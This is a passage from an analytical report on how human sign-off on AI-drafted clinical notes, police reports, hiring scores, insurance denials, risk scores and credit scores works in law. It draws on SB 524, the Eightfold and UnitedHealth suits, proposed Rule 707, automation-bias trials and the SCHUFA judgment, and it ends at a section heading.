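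Clinicians seem to edit AI-drafted notes most heavily where the notes contain the most judgment. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* cites an earlier analysis in which clinicians edited most drafts before signing, and made the heaviest edits in the assessment and plan, the section for the diagnosis and next steps. Some clinicians used the software only for sections they considered reliable. Those whose notes faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported spending more effort on corrections, so the amount of review seems to depend partly on whether the clinician expects someone else to question the note.

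The signed note also affects payment. American providers bill with codes for diagnoses and services, and the note has to support those codes. An insurer may read the same note to decide whether care was medically necessary. If nobody removes the false record of diabetes, it could justify a bill, reappear as medical history in another doctor's summary, and feed into the model that predicts how much nursing care the patient needs. An omission can hurt the patient more directly, because the insurer's reviewer has no reason to approve extra days for a wound the note doesn't mention.

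### Police reports and SB 524

Police departments use similar software. *SB 524* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that such a program can write a first draft of a report from the audio of an officer's body-worn camera. The officer then reviews and finalises the draft. A draft based on audio may miss whatever made no sound, such as a nod or a hand moving towards a pocket.

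Police reports also contain many small conclusions, such as "the driver became agitated". A defence lawyer would normally ask the officer what they saw that led them to write that. If the software supplied the phrase and the officer left it in, there may be no observation behind it. The digital-rights group EFF argues that companies deliberately built the technology to obscure which parts of a report the AI wrote, so it is hard to tell whether an officer is lying about who wrote what. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so a report can influence the charge and the plea offer without the officer testifying about its wording.

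The California Legislature's *SB 524*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025, requires a police report written wholly or partly by AI to disclose that prominently and name every AI program used. The officer must also sign the report to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require officers to disclose that they used AI to write reports, although EFF had earlier named Utah among the states passing laws on AI report-writing tools.

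The agency must also keep the first draft, meaning the initial document or narrative that AI alone produced, for as long as it keeps the official report. According to AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, agencies must keep an audit trail that identifies both the person who used the AI and any footage involved.

EFF values the retained AI draft of a police report because judges, defence lawyers and auditors can compare it with the final version and see which words came from the officer. If the two are identical, the officer's signature may be the only sign that anyone reviewed the text. They can't find details that both the software and the officer left out by comparing the two versions. They need the footage for that, so the audit trail may prove as useful as the draft.

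SB 524 provides that the AI's first draft of a police report is not the officer's statement. This is sensible, since the officer didn't write it, but a defence lawyer who finds that the draft contradicts the final report may struggle to present the contradiction as a change in the officer's story. The law's main duties concern disclosure and retention, and don't set a standard for the software's accuracy.

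### Consumer files and the Eightfold suit

A maker of medical software can escape duties if the software counts as record-keeping, but under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, a company takes on duties if its output counts as a report about a person. A "consumer report" is, roughly, information about someone's credit, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living that a consumer reporting agency supplies for decisions about credit, insurance or employment. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply to others. The definition of a report applies whether a person or a model wrote it, and information about "character" can easily be an inference.

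Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the maximum possible accuracy. It must show people their files on request and investigate the entries they dispute, usually within 30 days. It must also have employers certify that they will follow the Act (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, 2026). An employer needs the applicant's written permission before it obtains a report. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must warn them and give them a copy, and afterwards it must send a second notice. Lenders have a separate duty to give reasons for refusing credit.

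On 20 January 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants for large employers. Their lawyers' filing, Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, also cites two California statutes. The applicants argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports and that the company gave them no chance to see or dispute the reports. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports the allegation that Eightfold compiles data scraped from online sources, including social media profiles. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly gives people labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their application.

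The applicants need to show that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the required procedures, but they don't have to prove that the scores were biased or even wrong. The National Law Review puts the statutory damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. One such violation for each of a million applicants would bring the total to between $100 million and $1 billion.

Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues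 that the suit stretches a decades-old law to cover developers and that legislators should settle the matter.

In this report's terms, Eightfold wants the score to count as a tool output, and the applicants want it to count as a record. Much depends on where the data comes from and where it goes. Eightfold's description would be convincing if the software used only the résumés that applicants had sent to one employer and then deleted them, because the employer would be judging its own applicants with a purchased tool. But JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* describes an allegation that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and uses it to evaluate other people, and the same people for other jobs. A company that carried profiles from one employer to the next, or added outside data, would look much more like a credit bureau. TechTarget's point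 about the law's age is weaker, because the 1970 definition depends on the information's purpose, not the technology.

Even if the applicants win, they might get less than the Act is meant to provide. Someone whose profile lists the wrong former employer can send proof and have the entry corrected, but it is hard to imagine what proof would correct "introvert". An accuracy duty written for facts could still improve a model's inputs, but it gives people no obvious way to contest the model's conclusion.

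The case has moved from a California state court to the federal court for the Northern District of California. It appeared to be undecided in October 2026, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described it as a test of whether the FCRA applies to AI scores.

### AI output as evidence in American courts

Courts are normally suspicious of second-hand statements because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made them. The federal rules make an exception for business records. A court admits an entry that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the event, if the business routinely made and kept such records. A certificate can establish these conditions in place of a live witness. The exception covers opinions and diagnoses as well as events, though the opponent can still show that the source or the circumstances are untrustworthy.

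The usual justification for trusting business records is that a business relies on them and therefore has good reason to keep them accurate. This reasoning works well for a delivery log but less well for a prediction in the same database, because routine storage shows only that the business saves its predictions reliably. A hospital that uses the 14-day prediction to plan beds loses little if such predictions are often wrong, so its reliance on them is weak evidence in court that a particular patient needed 14 days.

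AI output can enter evidence even more easily when no human expert presents it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine a program. A party can certify that the output is authentic, but authentic output may still be unreliable. If a human expert offered the same conclusion, Rule 702 would require proof that the expert's method was reliable. The committee gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition match but merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

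The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap because it thought a party should not be able to "evade the reliability requirements" by leaving out the expert. This is very close to an official description of pathway arbitrage. The rule would apply if a party offered AI output without an expert and the same content would count as expert testimony if it came from a human. The party would have to show that the evidence helps the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that were applied reliably to the case. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

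Under the revised draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. In its note, the committee suggests that judges also ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether someone can reproduce the output.

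In public comments on the first draft, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A few commentators thought there was no problem yet. Most found the original term "machine-generated" too broad, and the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence".

The draft rule does not specify when a person's signature stops a document from being a product of AI. If a doctor signs a note with a diagnosis that an AI scribe inferred, the hospital can offer the note in court as the doctor's own entry. If courts decided that any signature was enough, a party could avoid the rule by having a person sign the output first.

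Rule 707 is not close to becoming law. In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek comments on the revised draft. Its parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

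### The English presumption and the Post Office

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until its repeal took effect in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who offered computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* recounts.

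The Post Office cases show the harm the presumption can cause. Horizon, the accounting software in Post Office branches, showed shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon (Mayer Brown, 2025). In the previous 11 years there had been 90 such convictions. Parliament passed an Act in May 2024 to quash the Horizon convictions.

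Courts treated figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, much as a later reader treats an entry in a medical chart, although Horizon was not AI. The software produced a balance that went into the branch's accounts, and the court treated a shortfall against that balance as missing money. To rebut the presumption that Horizon was working correctly, a subpostmaster needed evidence that it was faulty, most of which was held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

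The government opened a review with the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The ministry pointed out that making prosecutors prove every device was working could slow cases, a real concern when phones, tills and breath-testing machines all contain computers. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption was always questionable and calls for urgent reform. In September 2026 the ministry's page still listed the review only as a closed call for evidence, and the presumption appears to remain in place.

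Bringing back section 69 would help with software like Horizon, where a fault in the program produced the false figure. It would help less with an AI prediction, because a model can work as designed and still be wrong about a particular person. To judge that risk, a court would need to know how often the model is wrong in similar cases, which is closer to what Rule 707 would require.

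## Advice: recommendations that a person signs

When an insurer's reviewer signs off on a model's recommendation of 14 days of nursing care, the recommendation counts as advice. Advice tends not to be subject to the testing that regulated products need before sale or the appeal rights that come with automated decisions. The usual justification is that the reviewer checks the recommendation instead.

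This justification assumes that the person who signs is competent to judge the case, has enough time and information to disagree, does disagree when the advice is wrong, and answers for the result, which gives them a reason to take care. A specialist can't check a file in two seconds, and giving them an hour adds no scrutiny if they always agree with the advice.

The follow rate, which is the share of AI recommendations that the responsible person adopts, does not measure the AI's influence, which is how much decisions differ from those people would have made without it. A follow rate of 98% could mean that reviewers sign without reading, or that the tool is good and they agree with it. An insurer can calculate the follow rate from its logs, but to measure influence it would have to let some reviewers work without the tool.

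### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private company provides federal health insurance for older Americans. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), an account by a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

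His estate leads a proposed class action against UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. NaviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to end coverage.

UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps families and staff plan for discharge, for example by ordering safety equipment for the home. According to the filing, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who have eight to twelve weeks of training. The company says that only these physicians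 deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

If that is accurate, the people who sign are competent, and the prediction isn't advice to them. But according to the filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. At each review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a physician. The prediction can therefore affect when a physician first considers ending coverage, even if the physician never sees it. The effect may be small, since the coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule and Medicare expects periodic reviews anyway.

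Pressure on the coordinators would matter more. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a 14-day prediction, that is a little over three hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could keep one patient longer only by sending others home sooner. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to UnitedHealthcare in July 2026 that insurers insisted humans made all final denials, but that their subcommittee had documented ways staff "may have been pressured" to follow machine recommendations (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026).

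### What the appeal figures can show

The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter explains that this is the source of the 90% error rate often quoted for the tool. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 99.8%. The allegations do suggest that reviewers signed some bad denials and that almost nobody challenged the rest.

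Better figures exist for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility in the first place. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12%. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. NaviHealth, which handled half of the requests, denied 14%, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. According to the Senate letter, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7%.

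UnitedHealth states that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. If so, physicians made the June 2024 denials without the tool, and these numbers are not evidence against it. Some denials may have been reversed because of new paperwork rather than a mistake, but the inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care. A qualified person's signature was therefore a weak safeguard even without AI advice, so it would be unwise to assume that a doctor's involvement makes the software safe.

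### Where the UnitedHealth suit stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, and the remaining claims depend on whether the company kept that promise. The court doesn't have to decide whether nH Predict is accurate or whether Lokken needed more care.

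In its *Order* of 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool and how the company evaluated and paid the coordinators. These records could show whether staff were free to disagree with the tool. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code or the data, which will make it harder for the patients to show how often the predictions were wrong. The company objected that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court left that dispute for later.

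*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the review process they had paid for. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, issued in May, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December to ask the court to certify the class and set a timetable under which the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may slip, because at the September hearing the court moved one deadline and invited the parties to propose changes to others.

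### Medicare's rule on individual assessment

Since January 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage plans to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, including their medical history, their physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before a plan denies care on medical grounds, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review the denial.

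In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, explained how this applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end the patient's care based on that prediction alone. The plan has to look at the patient's condition before it stops paying.

The rule addresses competence and information directly, but it does much less to ensure that the reviewer disagrees when the software is wrong. A physician who opens every file, finds something in the notes consistent with discharge on day 14, and signs would satisfy the rule's wording even if they would have chosen day 25 without the prediction. To detect this, CMS would need to compare decisions made with and without the tool.

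Enforcement is also difficult for patients. They can appeal their own denials, but Medicare law can block a wider challenge under state law, as Judge Tunheim's ruling shows.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The Medicare rule depends on reviewers having time to look at the patient. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks whether claims meet certain requirements, and lawsuits allege that Cigna's doctors then signed large numbers of denials without reading the files. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) cites a report by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, with its doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

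At that rate, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes per claim, they would have taken 10,000 hours, or roughly 30 doctors working full-time for the two months. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes an allegation that a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The company describes PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Cigna says the process is standard in the industry and "not powered by AI or an algorithm".

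Part of this reply is reasonable. If a plan covers a cheap test only for certain diagnoses, and a claim lists a different one, reading the whole file will often change nothing. A doctor could check the rule once and apply it to a batch, and the average time per claim would then make the review look less careful than it was. Checking low-cost claims lightly can be an honest way to match review to risk. But when a doctor applies a rule to a batch, the rule determines the outcome of each claim, and the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's policies told customers a medical director would decide questions of medical necessity.

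Whether PxDx counts as AI matters less than Cigna suggests. The answer could determine which laws apply, but a doctor who has 1.2 seconds to review a recommendation has no more opportunity to disagree with a lookup table than with a neural network. On 31 March 2025, a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed. It was still pending in August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

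### One factor in a sentence

Judges have more time than Cigna's doctors reportedly took, and they give reasons in public. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a risk score in sentencing. Police had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the chance of reoffending, rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The program's maker treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not examine how it weighed his answers.

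The court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score as one factor, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether to supervise them in the community. Any report containing a score must also carry written warnings to judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have found that such tools disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

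A sentencing judge is competent and answers to appeal courts, but the ruling left judges with too little information. A judge who is warned that a score may be wrong can't tell from the warning whether it is wrong about the defendant, or in which direction to adjust it.

It is also hard to check whether a score was only "one factor" in a sentence. The court relied partly on the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. If so, the score neither harmed Loomis nor served any purpose in his sentencing. If the score did change the sentence, an appeal court has only the judge's own account of how much, and people are often poor at judging what influenced them.

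### Experiments with wrong advice

Green and Chen (2019) tested this use of a risk score on 554 online workers in *Disparate Interactions*. Each worker read descriptions of 25 defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk model's score. Their estimates were more accurate than those of workers who didn't see it, but less accurate than the model's alone, and they could not reliably judge the accuracy of the model or of their own estimates. The score also raised estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The workers were lay people with little at stake, so the experiment is only weak evidence about judges.

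Later studies tested professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were much less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

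Explanations may not help as much as regulators hope. One criterion in American device rules, for example, is whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, 73% of their diagnoses were correct. A deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that supposedly drove the prediction, which could have alerted them that the model was relying on the wrong areas. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Other kinds of explanation might work better.

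Training didn't solve the problem in a 2025 randomised trial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received sound recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Average scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. If the physicians had recognised and ignored the errors, the groups should have scored about the same.

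The trial is small, and errors in half of the cases would be unusual for a current model. Errors are rarer in practice, which helps patients overall but may make each one harder to notice, because a reviewer who has agreed with good advice a hundred times has little reason to expect the next recommendation to be bad. These experiments also used written cases or a laboratory setting, whereas a physician in a hospital can examine the patient, ask a colleague or change course the next day.

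People can also ignore good advice. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that a Kentucky law requiring judges to consider a risk score before trial led to a small rise in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits. So a professional's signature doesn't always hide a machine's decision, because sometimes the tool has little influence. Its effect has to be measured where people use it.

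### When people and AI do better together

Large language models have improved physicians' work in several trials. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 physicians to plan care for written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent longer on each case. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues tested a more structured method with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each made their own assessment, and the software then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the AI went second, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary reference tools.

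In both trials, though, the AI on its own did about as well as the physicians who used it. The trials support giving clinicians the software, but they give little support for exempting it from testing because a clinician is present. That exemption assumes that clinicians catch the software's mistakes, and so do better with it than it would do alone. Wilson and colleagues point out that a better model may lead to a worse combined result, because the gain from adding a person tends to disappear once the AI outperforms people. As of late 2026, models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so reviewers probably add less in some of these tasks than they did during the trials.

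The best evidence from real care comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Final results published in 2026 showed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, enough to conclude that screening with AI and fewer readings was no worse at preventing missed cancers.

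MASAI reduced human review and then measured what happened to patients. Neither UnitedHealth nor Cigna is known to have published such measurements for its tools. The radiologists in MASAI had clear images and a defined task, and having fewer readings to do may have given them more time for difficult cases. Missed cancers tend to appear within a couple of years, so the researchers could count them. But when an insurer wrongly sends a patient home, the harm may never enter the insurer's data unless the patient appeals.

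### Financial advice from chatbots

In all the cases so far, a professional signs the recommendation, but a person who asks a chatbot where to put their savings may have nobody to check the answer. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) distinguishes guidance, such as explaining how a pension works, from regulated advice, such as telling someone that a particular fund suits them. A firm that makes a personal recommendation of this kind generally needs FCA authorisation. The firm must assess whether the investment is suitable, and a customer who loses money through bad advice can complain to an ombudsman. Since April 2026, authorised firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", suggesting products to groups of customers in similar circumstances without a full individual assessment.

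A general-purpose chatbot can move from guidance to something very like a personal recommendation within one conversation. It may explain funds in general, then name one when the user adds that they are 58, have £40,000 and want to retire at 65. But Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, reports the FCA's published position that people who use general-purpose language models are not receiving regulated advice. The FCA also acknowledges that consumers increasingly rely on these models for financial decisions, and warns that the answers may be misleading, inaccurate or out of date.

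Fatchett, a solicitor, thinks that position deserves serious scrutiny, though he accepts there are legal complications. The wording of the law gives him some support. For most authorised firms, only personal recommendations count as regulated investment advice. A business without authorisation faces a broader test, which can cover advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment even if it isn't personal. It is less clear whether text that software generates in reply to a question is "advice" in the legal sense and, if so, who is giving it.

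The FCA's position has a practical defence. Fewer than one in ten UK adults receive regulated advice in a year, so for many people the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine or a friend. Making every chatbot follow the full rules for advisers could leave them with less help. However, the argument for professional sign-off doesn't justify the lighter treatment, because users may lack the expertise to spot a bad recommendation and bear the whole loss if they follow it. In January 2026, the FCA commissioned the Mills Review to examine how AI could reshape retail financial services and how regulation might need to respond. The review reported in July.

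### Whether a required signature can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who worked on the 2019 experiment, examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, and that requiring it gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools they would otherwise have to justify. If something then goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who signed.

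*Loomis* fits this argument fairly well. The Wisconsin court accepted a program whose method the defendant could not inspect, partly because a judge would weigh the score. But Green's objection also depends on what agencies would do without the oversight rule. If they would reject the tool, the rule does harm by making the tool acceptable. If they would use it anyway, removing the reviewer would give people one less chance to catch a mistake. There is little direct evidence about which is more common.

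Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism to companies and researchers. They use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it look safe. Part of their complaint is about the metaphor. In robotics, a human can be part of a real control loop, receiving information from the machine and giving instructions that change what it does. But someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague only receives information. A company can use the same phrase for a reviewer who must approve each denial and for one who only receives a list of them.

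Wilson and colleagues distinguish systems in which the AI acts and people may intervene from those in which people decide with the AI's help. UnitedHealth describes its process as the second kind, while the allegations against Cigna describe a process in which the machine's result stands unless a doctor intervenes. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect. If the human has no evident effect, they think the claim of oversight is probably humanwashing.

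Making a named person responsible can still help, but only if that person has some control over the process. Someone who expects to explain a decision may check it more carefully, and a patient knows whom to question. But a medical director who must clear thousands of claims can't fix the workload by being more careful, so holding them responsible may mainly protect the company that set the workload. Regulators seem to hold a similar view. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, consider it more important to retain overall accountability.

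A promise that a human will decide can also have legal value, even if the human does little. UnitedHealth's members can still sue because their plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide. If the documents had said that software might end coverage, the members would have lost much of the basis for their contract claims, regardless of nH Predict's accuracy.

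## Decisions: when a credit score settles the outcome

It can be hard to say who made a decision when two companies share the work. In consumer lending, a credit bureau collects data about people and calculates a score that predicts how reliably each person will pay. According to vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, companies use such scores to decide on contracts and their terms, for both loans and purchases on account. If a bank refuses a loan because of a low score and the applicant asks why, the bank can point to the score, and the bureau can say that the bank made the decision.

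The bank and the credit bureau can each avoid explaining a refusal without lying, because the bank generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score, and the bureau didn't refuse the loan. Blasek (2025) describes this problem at SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, which used more than 250 criteria to produce six scores for different industries. Applicants received only general information about scoring, because no company accepted that it had made an automated decision. SCHUFA in effect presented its score as advice. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that such a score can itself be a decision.

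### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

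The answer determines what the bureau must do for her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The Court treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person can generally contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

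One of Article 22's three conditions is that there must be a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. The Court read the term broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble says a decision "may include a measure", and held that a calculated probability of repayment can count as a decision.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. The Court considered this condition met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. It looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at how the bank handled the application. On this reasoning, a bank can't take the score outside Article 22 by having an employee who follows the score sign each refusal.

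For the condition about effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that when a consumer applies for a bank loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". It concluded that a bureau's scoring is automated decision-making if another company "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court then considered the consequences of treating the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision. Article 22 would not apply to the bureau, even though its calculation largely determined the result, and the Court saw a risk that companies would circumvent the law this way. The applicant would also be left without an explanation, because the bureau would not owe her one if it had made no automated decision, and the bank generally would not have the information even if it did owe her one.

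"In almost all cases" describes only how often the bank refuses applicants with low scores. It doesn't show how many of them the bank would have refused anyway based on their income and debts. The Court didn't ask for a comparison with lending decisions made without the score, and a single applicant could hardly supply one. Under this test, a score will therefore sometimes count as decisive when the bank would have refused the applicant without it. The bureau may then have to give an explanation it didn't owe, but the opposite mistake would leave an applicant with no explanation.

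### A bureau that cannot see inside the bank

The main objection to the ruling is that it makes a credit bureau's duties depend on how lenders use its scores. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two lenders. One refuses everyone below a cut-off, and the other uses the score only to choose between otherwise equal applicants. Calculating the score is a decision in the first case and probably not in the second. SCHUFA has to know its duties before it calculates the score, but it may not know then how each lender will use it.

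The way bureaus work in practice weakens this objection. OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich, relied on a bureau's undisputed account that it calculates a new score each time a customer requests one, and that the result can vary with the customer's industry. The bureau therefore knows which customer is requesting a score and could require customers by contract to report how they use it. Those reports might not be accurate, since a bank gains nothing from admitting that it nearly always follows the score.

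The Munich court considered the plaintiff's request to declare the bureau's scoring unlawful inadmissible because it didn't specify which score was at issue. Someone challenging a score may therefore have to base the claim on one particular calculation.

### What the bureau has to explain

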